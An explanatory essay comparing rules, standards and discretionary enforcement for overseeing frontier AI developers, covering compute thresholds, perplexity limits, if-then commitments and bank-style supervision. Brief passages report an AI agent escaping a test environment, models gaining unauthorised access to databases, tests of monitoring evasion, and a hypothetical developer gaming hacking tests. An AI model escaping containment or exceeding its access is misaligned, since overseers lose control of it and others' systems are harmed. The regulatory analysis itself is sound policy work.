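# Rules, standards and discretionary enforcement in the oversight of frontier AI developers

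## Rules, standards and discretion: what the terms mean

Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. These models can help with harmful as well as useful work, and governments have begun to oversee how the companies test and release them. Much of the public argument is about how strict this oversight should be. A separate question, familiar to lawyers from aviation, banking and tax, is what form it should take. A government can specify exactly what a developer must do, set a goal and monitor how the developer pursues it, or let an official decide about each model individually.

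A law against driving faster than 70 miles per hour on a motorway is a bright-line rule because lawmakers fix its content in advance and anyone with a speedometer can check whether a driver has kept to it. A law telling people to "drive at a reasonable speed" is a principles-based standard. It states a goal and leaves drivers to decide what speed is reasonable on a wet road at night, and an officer or a court to judge the choice afterwards. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung et al., 2024) uses both examples in discussing how governments might regulate frontier AI. Case-by-case discretion is an official's power to allow, restrict or forbid an activity without published criteria that bind the decision. An example would be an officer at the slip road who decides each morning who may drive that day.

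Some US agencies have exercised broad discretion with little explanation of how they decided. In 1983 the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, compared nine programmes. It found that in the late 1960s members of the federal Parole Board interviewed prisoners and decided whether to release them without giving reasons. The Comptroller of the Currency, who charters national banks, made very little effort to state precise criteria before 1976, and in that year's policy statement reserved the right to depart from them.

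Suppose a legislature wants to stop developers from releasing models that give serious help to cyberattacks. A bright-line rule might ban developers from releasing any model that completes more than 20 of the 100 hacking tasks in an annex (the figures are invented) when a tester follows the annexed procedure. A standard might ban them from releasing any model that gives serious help to cyberattacks, and require each developer to take reasonable steps to find out whether its model does. A law based on case-by-case discretion would require developers to get approval from the director of an AI agency before releasing a frontier model, and would allow the director to refuse or attach conditions.

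A developer whose model completes 19 of the tasks may go ahead under the rule, even if those 19 are the ones attackers need most. Under the standard, the developer has to decide what "serious" means, record its reasons and expect officials to dispute them. Standards therefore usually come with supervision, which is continuing oversight by officials who may demand information and press a firm to change its practice. Under discretion, the director considers the score but is not bound by it, and might approve one company's model at 30 and refuse another's at 15. The refused company would have no published criterion to argue from, whereas a standard would give it one, however loosely worded.

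### Three choices that are easy to confuse

People who call for "clear rules" or "flexibility" often mean several things at once. A government can choose separately how precise a requirement is, who fills in its content and when, and how much freedom the enforcing official has, and it can combine these choices in unexpected ways.

Schuett and colleagues place requirements on a spectrum of precision, from "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" to an order to test for dangerous capabilities using a named protocol. A single law can contain requirements of differing precision, and a requirement can become more or less precise over time. The US definition of disability for social security began in 1956 as a short general text with nine vaguely described impairments, and by 1978 officials were using a grid of four variables to decide hard cases. US nuclear regulation became less prescriptive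 from the 1990s, after detailed requirements had proved burdensome without preventing major accidents.

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, and judges or officials give a standard its content afterwards. Either can be simple or elaborate. A tax code is a rule with thousands of parts, and a court could judge "reasonable speed" by checking the weather or by hearing a week of expert evidence on tyres. Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, again separates the amount of detail from when it is decided.

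Different bodies can also supply the content within one regime, so a vague statute can lead to very precise instructions that no legislator wrote. A legislature may state a goal, a regulator may narrow it, and a technical body such as the International Organization for Standardization may publish a detailed specification. Engineers call that specification a "standard" too, which causes some confusion. In the EU, a firm that follows a specification from an officially appointed body is presumed to comply with the law.

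Enforcement discretion is the choice of whom to inspect, charge or penalise, and it exists even where the requirement is a precise rule. If the speed limit is 70 and most drivers are doing 75, the police can lawfully stop almost anyone. ACUS described US rules on transporting hazardous materials as extremely lengthy and detailed, down to the exact method of compliance. Yet the Department of Transportation gave its lawyers hardly any explicit instructions on whom to charge or what penalty to seek, within a maximum of $10,000 per violation. This discretion let the lawyers go easy on people caught by an over-broad rule, which is why ACUS thought it sensible, but it would also have let them go easy on friends.

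A vague standard can produce consistent decisions. US securities law restricts resale by an "underwriter", a vague term, and for years the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission answered written queries about particular sales by individual letter. ACUS judged that replacing the letters with precise criteria probably did not improve quality control much, because the letters had come from a highly centralised process. The Parole Board worked under an extremely vague statute, but it made its decisions more consistent by adopting guidelines in 1971 that matched the severity of the offence and the likelihood of reoffending to a range of detention periods. There are few frontier developers, and one office could deal with all of them, so a vague standard need not lead to inconsistent decisions. That office could still make the same mistake repeatedly or consistently favour one company.

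### What each form costs

In Kaplow's economic comparison, rules typically cost more to create than standards but less to apply. The difference depends on who has to work out what the law demands, and how often. To write the hacking-test rule, officials must find out beforehand which tasks measure dangerous skill and what score is too high, but they do this only once. To write the standard, they need only agree on the goal, but then every developer must work out what the goal means for its own model, and every official or judge who reviews the case must do so again.

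Suppose a rule costs 50 to write and 0.1 each time someone applies it, while a standard costs 5 to write and 2 each time. After *n* decisions, the rule has cost 50 + 0.1*n* and the standard 5 + 2*n*, so the rule is cheaper from the 24th decision on. After 100 decisions, the rule has cost 60 and the standard 205. A "decision" here is any occasion on which someone applies the law, including when a company lawyer checks a planned release, so there can be far more decisions than court cases.

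The sum changes if the rule goes stale. Suppose new attack methods make the annexed test worthless within a year, and officials must spend another 50 every year on a fresh one while the wording of the standard stays as it is. Over five years the totals come out like this:

| Decisions per year | Rule, written once | Rule, rewritten yearly | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 | 255 | 105 |
| 40 | 70 | 270 | 405 |

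With 10 decisions a year, a standard is worse than a rule that lasts but much better than one that does not. With 40 a year, the rule is better even if officials keep rewriting it. Frequent rewriting raises the break-even point from 24 decisions in total to about 26 every year. Fast-moving technology is therefore an argument for standards only where decisions are few. Someone who expects thousands of regulated releases and updates a year could agree that AI is changing as fast as claimed and still prefer rules.

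The sums leave out an effect on behaviour that Kaplow stresses. People are more likely to act as a rule intends when they can cheaply find out what it means for them, whereas much of a standard's content is settled only after they have acted. This effect probably matters less for frontier developers than for motorists. ACUS made a similar point about securities sales, where the lawyers and brokers were mostly repeat players with reputations to protect and did not need precise wording to comply. The sums also treat every cost as known. A developer usually knows much better than any official what a safeguard would cost it, and if the law requires only "reasonable" precautions, the developer has a motive to exaggerate that cost.

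### How well a requirement fits its purpose

*The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (Diver, 1983) proposes three tests for the wording of a rule. The words should have one accepted meaning among the people who must follow the rule (transparency), those people should be able to apply it to a real situation without much effort (accessibility), and the behaviour it produces should match its purpose (congruence).

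Diver tried the tests on a US aviation rule that barred anyone who had turned 60 from piloting a commercial flight. The rule is easy to understand and quick to apply, but it grounds many healthy pilots and may let some unfit younger ones fly. A ban on pilots who pose "an unreasonable risk of an accident" seems closer to the rule's purpose, but people will keep disagreeing about what it covers. Tables combining age, flying hours, blood pressure, eyesight and a dozen other measures could be both clear and accurate, but tedious to use. Exceptions raise the same problems. An exemption for "reasonably healthy" sixty-year-olds is vague, while one for those who can lift a given weight and run five miles in 40 minutes is clear but has little to do with flying.

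Diver also sketched a way to measure these three qualities, though he warned that it would be expensive and would yield only proxies. Researchers would give a set of hypothetical cases to a sample of the people a rule addresses. The share who agree with one another indicates transparency, the share who give the answer the rulemaker wanted indicates congruence, and the time they take indicates accessibility. The hacking-test rule would score well on agreement, and its accessibility would depend on how hard the test is to run. It would do worst on congruence, because one model might complete 25 textbook exercises and be useless to a real attacker, while another completes 15 and can find an unknown flaw in power grid software.

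Lawyers call a requirement over-inclusive if it covers cases that its purpose gives no reason to regulate, like the harmless model with 25 correct answers, and under-inclusive if it misses cases that its purpose calls for, like the dangerous one with 15. A compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which legal duties apply, can also err in both directions. People can also make a rule under-inclusive after it takes effect. Toner and Fist, who ran workshops on frontier AI regulation in 2023, note that when US financial institutions had to report transactions above $10,000, many customers split large transactions into smaller ones.

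Standards can be over- or under-inclusive in practice even when their wording is not. Schuett and colleagues list it as an advantage of principles that they are usually neither, and this is true on paper, because a ban on "serious help to cyberattacks" covers serious help and nothing else. Diver counted the errors people make when they apply a text, and vague texts lead to such errors because readers misjudge what they cover. More precision may simply replace errors of application with errors of drafting, but ACUS saw no reason to believe that precise wording leads to more mistakes overall, or to more harmful ones. Errors of application should be counted, since any harm comes from the models that developers actually release.

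The cost of errors can easily outweigh the costs that Kaplow's comparison starts from. The invented figures for a rule that officials write once can be extended so that the rule gives the wrong answer in one decision out of ten and the standard in one out of twenty. If each error costs 10, the rule then needs about 32 decisions to become the cheaper option, up from 24. If each error costs 40, the rule never becomes cheaper. With the two error rates swapped and each error costing 10, the rule becomes cheaper after 19 decisions. Where a mistake could lead to a successful attack on a hospital network, the choice depends almost entirely on which design leads to fewer grave mistakes, and evidence is needed to determine that.

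It also matters whether the mistakes are too strict or too lenient. The US aviation regulator refused every request for an exemption from the age limit for pilots, apparently because retiring a fit pilot early harms society much less than a crash does.

Permission to release a model resembles a bank charter more than a speed limit. Applications are few, each is worth a great deal, and the official has to predict what will happen after approval. Diver observed that, for roughly these reasons, policymakers tend to write vaguer criteria for licences than for prohibitions. ACUS concluded that precise chartering criteria would probably not be worth the effort of developing. But it thought the rules could be far more precise for immigration officials, who had similar latitude in deciding which foreigners already in the country could become permanent residents. Critics said the vague criteria for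 those decisions encouraged inconsistent results and political intervention.

### Capture, selective enforcement and real safety investment

Political intervention of that kind can lead to selective enforcement, which means treating like cases differently for reasons unrelated to the purpose of the law. Selective enforcement is an abuse of enforcement discretion, and precise rules do not prevent it. For example, police enforcing an exact speed limit can use their discretion well by stopping the fastest cars first, or abuse it by stopping speeding drivers because their bumper stickers support a particular party.

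Regulatory capture happens when regulation is bent towards the interests of the firms it is meant to restrain. Toner and Fist say that anyone designing frontier AI regulation has to consider the risk of capture by powerful incumbents. Capture can happen wherever someone decides what the law requires. With a rule, it is most likely during drafting, when companies may be the only ones who understand the test the rule sets. With a standard, it is most likely over many meetings between supervisors and the firms they supervise. With case-by-case discretion, it can happen in a single telephone call.

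Real safety investment is spending that lowers the chance or size of harm, rather than only making a developer look compliant. Under the hacking-test rule, a developer could train its model to fail the 100 annexed tasks and leave its other hacking skills intact. Paying for monitoring that catches attackers who use the model might prevent far more harm, but it would not change the score. Under standards, Schuett and colleagues expect some firms to over-comply, spending more on precaution than the law's purpose calls for, and others to under-comply, spending less, depending on each firm's attitude to risk.

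### Who oversees frontier developers in late 2026

In the EU, the European Commission and its AI Office gained powers on 2 August 2026 to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. The Commission can evaluate models before release, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, which Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, read as a sign of active enforcement. The Act combines rules and standards. A compute threshold helps to determine which models carry the heaviest duties, while the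 duty to assess and reduce serious risks is open-ended, and a voluntary Code of Practice fills in some of the detail. In the US, California's SB 53, a 2025 statute, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks that describe how they assess and limit severe risks. At the federal level, Executive Order 14409 bears on the release of individual models.

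## The case for bright-line rules

In June 2026 the Trump administration in effect limited the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, called this a de facto licensing scheme. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* instead proposes a federal law with a "fair and clearly defined procedure" for prohibiting, restricting or pausing a model's deployment in the most serious cases. Under it, penalties would not depend on "political whims".

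Supporters of bright-line rules often argue first that they help developers plan. A frontier training run can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and the developer commits most of that money months before it has a model. If the law sets a numerical threshold, engineers can work out which duties will apply before they start training, rather than waiting for an official to decide after the money is spent.

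Small companies have a further reason to want rules, because a start-up with twenty employees can read a numerical threshold as easily as a company with a large Washington office can. Under a standard, the larger company can pay more lawyers to argue about what "reasonable" means, and under case-by-case discretion it is more likely to know the official who decides. Breaches of a rule are also easier to prove. A prosecutor who accuses a developer of reporting an incident late needs little more than the dates of the incident and the report, but proving inadequate risk management requires expert witnesses, and the developer will call experts of its own.

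Bright-line rules may also leave less room for bribery. In *A Reason for Quantity Regulation* (2001), the economists Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer argued that crude limits on quantity can be a better choice than taxes because they are easier to enforce, and that they suit settings where enforcers can be corrupted. Economists tend to prefer taxes because they let the people who value an activity most carry on and pay for it. But to check whether a shop has paid a tax on Sunday trading, someone has to go through its accounts, and a bribed inspector can report that they are in order. If Sunday trading is banned, anyone walking past can see that an open shop is breaking the rule.

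Bright-line rules give officials less opportunity to demand favours from developers. Suppose that releasing a model is worth $500 million to its developer (an invented figure). If an official is free to refuse the release, approval is worth up to $500 million to the company, and the official could ask for a favour or political loyalty in return without breaking any published criterion. Under a bright-line rule, a developer that meets the criterion doesn't depend on the official's discretion. The official could still agree to hide a breach in return for a favour, but an employee or rival who knows the figures that show the breach could expose them both.

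Glaeser and Shleifer's argument supports a crude rule only if the corruption it prevents would do more harm than the mistakes it causes, so someone who trusts the officials has less reason to accept such a rule. Even under a rule, officials can choose whom they investigate. ARI's proposal is only partly a bright line, because one of its grounds for stopping a model, that it "poses substantial risks to public safety", is a standard. The agency would have to follow fixed steps but would have a good deal of discretion in judging the risk itself.

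### Bright lines in current AI law

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 both contain fixed numbers, though not for everything.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Above 10^25 operations, the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" | Above 10^26 operations, a model counts as a "frontier model" |
| Company revenue | No threshold for the systemic-risk duties | The heaviest duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, affiliates included |
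| Reporting serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

The EU requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", which is a standard. The voluntary Code of Practice turns it into fixed deadlines for the developers that sign: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, sets a 72-hour deadline.

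A 15-day reporting deadline is easy to check once the start date is settled, but the start date can be disputed. In California, the count starts when the developer discovers a "critical safety incident", and a developer that investigates slowly will discover one later.

The revenue threshold exempts small companies from the heaviest duties, such as writing and publishing a safety framework, but it also exempts some companies that are large in ways that matter for safety. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no product on sale yet could train a model using more than 10^26 operations without having to publish a framework. It would still have to report incidents and publish some information when it released the model.

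### How to count a training run

Compute thresholds are measured in single arithmetic operations, such as multiplications. For the usual kind of language model, engineers estimate the total as 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and *D* is the number of tokens (the fragments of words in its training text). For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with 150 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (1.5 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU threshold.

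That sum covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then post-train the model, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Under the preamble to the EU Act, the total includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. Under SB 53, it includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) reported industry estimates that post-training took up 10 to 20% of the total. If the share is 15%, the total for the model in the example is about 1.06 × 10^25 operations, and the EU's extra duties apply.

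Other cases are harder. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count computation twice if a run fails halfway and has to restart from a saved copy, and whether to count an experimental technique that yielded no improvement. If a model keeps learning after release, its total computation might never stop growing. If a developer uses a better design discovered by a covered model to train a second model with much less computation, lawmakers have to decide whether the same duties apply to the second model. These questions can be answered, but two states could answer them differently, and a developer close to the threshold has a motive to prefer whichever method gives the lower figure.

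### Why a compute threshold goes stale

Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that no research has found that models become dangerous at 10^26 operations. The figure appeared in SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Most of the bill's supporters treated the figure as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

As computation gets cheaper, more ordinary models cross a fixed threshold, and regulators spend their time on companies nowhere near the frontier. Meanwhile, as training gets more efficient, developers can build powerful models without reaching the threshold. Suppose the computation needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year (an invented rate). A dangerous capability that takes 3 × 10^26 operations to train today will take 10^26 next year, which is no longer above California's threshold. After four years it will take less than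 4 × 10^24, which is below the EU's threshold too.

Soon after the veto, OpenAI released o1. Much of the model's skill at mathematics and coding came from reinforcement learning and from the time it spent reasoning about each question. A threshold based on training computation does not measure how long a model reasons in use. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered the smaller o1-mini, which outperformed many frontier models in those subjects.

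Stronger evidence came on 4 December 2026, when Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported his statement in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The count includes post-training, according to backslashN in the LessWrong forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Another user in the thread noted that Anthropic's largest models could still be above the threshold. If they are, Anthropic remains a "frontier developer" under California law, but the law does not require it to publish a report when it releases its smaller models.

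McCandlish said that Anthropic had always regarded 10^26 as a starting point and had been recommending 10^25 since June. Anthropic says the lower threshold would probably burden it more than most of its competitors, because it believes it trains more efficiently than they do. That makes the recommendation more credible than a company's usual advice on thresholds. But the tenfold cut would help only for a limited time, offsetting about two years of progress at the hypothetical rate above.

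### Moving the line, or drawing it around the company

Defenders of thresholds reply that officials can update them. The European Commission may amend the 10^25 figure and may designate a model below it as a systemic risk. A developer whose model exceeds the figure may argue that the model poses no such risk. In California, the Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend that the legislature change them.

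Frequent updates reduce some of the savings that Kaplow expected from rules, and they reintroduce discretion. An official who can designate a particular model can use that power to threaten its developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan object more fundamentally that even an expert agency with perfect timing would be updating a proxy that tracks danger less and less well. They also see a problem with the obvious alternative of imposing legal duties once a developer finds a dangerous capability in its model, because developers would then have a reason not to look for one.

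They propose applying the law to companies instead of models. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare AI companies with banks, where a failure of process can make a safe product risky overnight, and contrast them with drug makers, whose products rarely become riskier after they leave the factory. Some dangers also have little to do with any single model. A company might fail to protect an algorithm that a foreign government wants to steal, or might run hundreds of small models together, none of which would reach a compute threshold alone.

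A spending trigger would cover well-funded laboratories that sell nothing, which California's revenue threshold misses. Lawmakers would probably need to revise it less often than a compute threshold, since the list of companies spending billions on AI changes more slowly than their training methods do. But a company that learned to build a frontier model for $200 million would fall outside it, just as an efficient training run falls below a compute threshold. The sample text also defines the relevant research by its "express or foreseeable aim" of producing something like human-level reasoning, and a company's lawyers could dispute whether its research has that aim. The trigger determines only which companies are covered, and Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open whether those companies should face strict rules or broad standards.

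### If-then commitments and Anthropic's change of policy

Before any of these laws took effect, developers had drawn lines for themselves. In an if-then commitment, a company promises that if its model gains a particular dangerous capability, the company will have particular safeguards in place before going further. Anthropic published the first prominent set in September 2023 as its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with similar documents. For example, if a Claude model could substantially help someone with basic technical training make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to meet a higher standard of protection against theft and misuse before releasing the model. If it could not provide the required safeguards, it had to pause.

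It proved hard to determine whether a model had crossed the threshold for stricter safeguards. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied those safeguards without having established that the model had crossed the threshold, because its tests could no longer rule that out.

In February 2026 Anthropic issued a third version of the policy and dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. The new version separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do, and moved many of the strictest safeguards into the second category. Anthropic promised instead to publish safety goals and regular risk reports. It kept a narrower commitment to consider delay if it was leading the race and saw a significant risk of catastrophe. Anthropic explained that capability thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it expected, that governments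 had been slow to act, and that no company could achieve some of the higher safeguards alone. It also argued that if it stopped while others continued, less careful developers would set the pace.

Supporters of binding rules can use much of this explanation. A law that applied to every developer would remove the fear of falling behind domestic rivals, though not foreign ones. ARI says that all three leading developers have walked back or worked around their own safety commitments over the past two years, and that no external standard prevented them from doing so. But the tests were ambiguous, and a legislature that had written Anthropic's old thresholds into a statute would have had the same trouble deciding whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed them, with less information to go on.

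Companies have also paused without a binding promise. In September 2026, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a closed test environment, a pause it said came "at a real competitive cost", according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). In late November, Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by six weeks over concerns about self-improving AI, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). Each company chose when to pause and for how long, and no rule would have stopped it from choosing otherwise.

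### OpenAI's proposed limit on perplexity

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed that developers agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* treats these limits as temporary. They could loosen as safety methods improve, and a developer would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one. The suggested measure is perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki had proposed eight days earlier.

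Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A tester takes a passage that the model has never seen and records, at every token, the probability *p* that the model assigned to the token that came next. The average of −ln *p* is the loss, or log-perplexity, and perplexity is *e* raised to that number. A model that always assigns the right token a probability of one half has a loss of ln 2, about 0.69, and a perplexity of 2, which is equivalent to choosing between two equally likely options. Better predictors have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity that developers agree not to go below.

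Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that better prediction drives most progress in AI. He expected further transformative abilities to appear at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's scale, and wanted developers to stop at an agreed point until they had reached a concrete milestone in monitoring their models. One clear advantage of this measure over a compute threshold is that it reflects more efficient pretraining, which improves perplexity even if the amount of computation stays the same.

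Officials may also have very little time to think. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, studied the log-perplexity scores OpenAI published for 13 of its models, all measured on code from its own codebase. They fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the earlier rate, OpenAI would have taken more than two years to use up a margin of 0.05. At the later rate, it would take about four months.

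Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own, but argued that the measure was incomplete as the basis for a limit. It does not register reinforcement learning at all. Faisal gives the figures that Kaplan used, which set each model's loss beside its score on Anthropic's version of a general capability index:

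| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A floor of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which was more capable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observed that OpenAI's pretraining scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A perplexity limit would also have missed nearly all the progress that users saw in those years. Kaplan warned that a limit would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

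Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* tries to measure how much progress would continue under such a limit. Ivanov estimated how fast the capability scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models rose when perplexity stayed the same. They rose 6.9 points a year, against 13.3 for the best open models overall, so a limit could at most have halved the speed of progress, which would still be a substantial slowdown. Ivanov doubts that the result carries over neatly to the leading companies, particularly if a limit left them with nothing else to improve.

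It is easy to show how a developer could game a perplexity limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. It gives every Z in the test passage a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite, the worst possible score. An auditor would easily spot that trick but might miss a subtler one. Scores can also mislead when nobody is gaming them. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's tokenizer splits words into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers its perplexity per token and would make its models look closer to the limit than they are. This second problem seems fixable, since Ivanov adjusted for it and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily prepare a shared test.

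Kaplan would replace the single limit with a capability score taken after post-training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors working inside the companies would check the results. As Constantin reported, OpenAI's post does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it.

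Larsen and colleagues support the perplexity limit despite its faults, as a first standard that developers could tighten later. They would prefer one that also restricted research into better algorithms. Otherwise companies would keep making discoveries they could not use, and progress could jump when someone lifted or broke the limit. They also want a reasonable third party to adjudicate, who could not rely on the perplexity score alone. If a company began training its models to predict several tokens at once and its perplexity scores got worse, the adjudicator would have to decide whether the company had adopted a better method or found a way round the limit.

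## The case for principles-based standards with close supervision

Supporters of principles-based standards think frontier AI will keep raising questions like the one facing that adjudicator, which no one can settle by looking up a number. They would have the law state a goal, and would put their effort into the people who judge whether a developer has met it.

Schuett and colleagues made the fullest version of this argument in 2024. They advise governments to begin with high-level principles, such as a duty to reduce the risks from frontier systems to an acceptable level. They also recommend that officials and independent third parties closely monitor how each developer applies these principles, and that governments urgently hire people who can tell a good safety measure from a poor one. Governments should then gradually turn the principles into rules as good practices become established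 and officials learn more.

The proposed supervision is quite intrusive. Before deploying a new system, a developer might have to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. Some officials might work permanently in the developers' offices. Officials would be able to correct practices that fell short, and outside auditors would check whether a company had followed its own safety policy. Companies that do not build frontier systems would face much lighter requirements.

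Schuett and colleagues would write reporting duties precisely from the start, because governments already know roughly what information they want from developers, who have commercial reasons to withhold it. They place cybersecurity between precise rules and broad principles, because national security agencies know a great deal about keeping spies out of buildings and networks but less about attacks that work only on AI.

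### How precise should a testing requirement be?

Schuett and colleagues argue that how precise a requirement should be depends on how well people understand the risk, whether anyone knows what behaviour would reduce it, how much legal certainty matters, and how far the companies' interests differ from the public's. They say the choice of who fills in the detail depends on who knows most, who can update the text fastest, whose interests fit the law's purpose, and whether a legislature or regulator can keep control of the body it delegates to.

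A statute could, for example, simply require developers to test their systems for dangerous capabilities by adequate methods. A more precise statute would mention red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. It would also list the kinds of capability to look for, require independent testers, and make developers take the results into account before release. A regulation could then fix the timing and methods of the tests, and a technical standard could set out a step-by-step protocol. Schuett and colleagues would instead keep the requirement abstract at all three levels, even in the technical standard, where readers would normally expect the detail.

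Their main reason is that elicitation, the work of drawing out what a model can do, is difficult. A model's score depends on how testers prompt it, which tools they give it, what software they build around it and whether they train it further. Suppose a standards body's fixed protocol for the 100 hacking tasks allows one attempt per task and no tools, and a model completes 12. The developer's engineers then give the same model a terminal and several attempts, and it completes 35 (both figures are invented). Anyone relying on the official protocol would have thought the model fairly harmless. The best techniques also vary between models, so a protocol corrected for this model might fail on the next.

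Supervision is also harder if only a developer's engineers know how to get the best out of a model, because an official who sees a low score can't easily tell whether the model is weak or the engineers didn't try very hard. The official can ask for the methods as well as the score, and can let outside testers try to beat the score. An office with inside access to several companies can also compare how much effort each one made, which no single developer can do.

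### The seven assumptions in late 2026

Schuett and colleagues list seven assumptions behind their advice, and accept that more rules might be better for a government that disputes any of them.

| Assumption (2024) | How it stands in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Risks are poorly understood and change quickly | Mostly holds, though some risks are now well documented |
| Many safety practices are immature | Somewhat weaker |
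| Developers are best placed to improve safety practices | Mostly holds |
| Developers' incentives differ from the public interest | Holds |
| Regulators lack expertise and information | Holds for expertise, weaker for information |
| Regulators can judge company practices better than they can write detailed rules | Largely untested |
| Developers can cope with legal uncertainty | Holds for the largest companies |

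Knowledge of the risks has improved unevenly. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, reports that models have exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to external databases. Lawmakers can write more precise rules about dangers they have seen. But the report also warns of new problems if AI fully automates AI research, and nobody yet knows which safeguards a rule should require in that case.

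Safety practices have matured enough that leading developers now routinely publish frameworks and test results. The tests are less mature, as Anthropic found when it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed one of the company's thresholds. Many of the experts needed to improve the tests still work for developers, although specialist evaluators such as METR, a non-profit, also do some of this work.

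Anthropic said it dropped its promise to pause because pausing would let less careful rivals set the pace, and this explanation supports the fourth assumption. The implication for regulation is less clear, because a company that puts profit before safety will interpret a principle to suit itself but will also look for loopholes in a rule. Schuett and colleagues admit that they cannot say which design this favours, and conclude only that such companies need close oversight.

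Officials in Brussels and California have gained legal rights to information since 2024, but hiring staff has been harder. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, put base pay for senior technical staff at the EU's AI Office at $52,000 to $109,000. The UK's AI Security Institute pays $126,000 to $175,000 for comparable roles, and leading AI companies' European offices typically pay $241,000 to $422,000. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit, but it had 36 when enforcement began in August.

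The proposal depends on the sixth assumption. It is plausible in general, since an examiner can mark an essay without being able to write rules for producing a good one. But the examiner still has to know the subject. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information only in August, so there is hardly any evidence yet on how well its staff can judge a frontier developer's safety work.

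California's revenue threshold reduces the problem of legal uncertainty because its heaviest duties apply only to companies that can afford to dispute what a principle means. A young company in the EU with one large model and few lawyers might find its duties much harder to interpret.

### What supervisors would do

Bank supervisors have long overseen firms that know more about their own business than the government does. They read internal documents, interview staff at every level, examine new products before launch and press a bank to change practices that worry them. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills argues for overseeing AI companies in a similar way. Supervisors, as Wills describes them, can gather information without opening a formal investigation and have discretion over how to act on it. They need the information to avoid guessing, and the discretion to respond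 to an unforeseen danger before the company has broken an existing rule.

Under Wills's scheme, a legislature would forbid certain activities, such as training a model above a compute threshold, unless the developer submitted to supervision. Supervisors would begin with regular reports on the developer's activities, safeguards and test results. They could ask for more information when something looked wrong and sit in on internal meetings. At first they might mostly spread good safety practices from one company to another. If serious risks emerged, they could delay a release, require changes to a system or, in extreme cases, revoke the developer's licence. They would also find out about powerful, unannounced models that a company was using internally, which officials would miss under a law that applied only at release.

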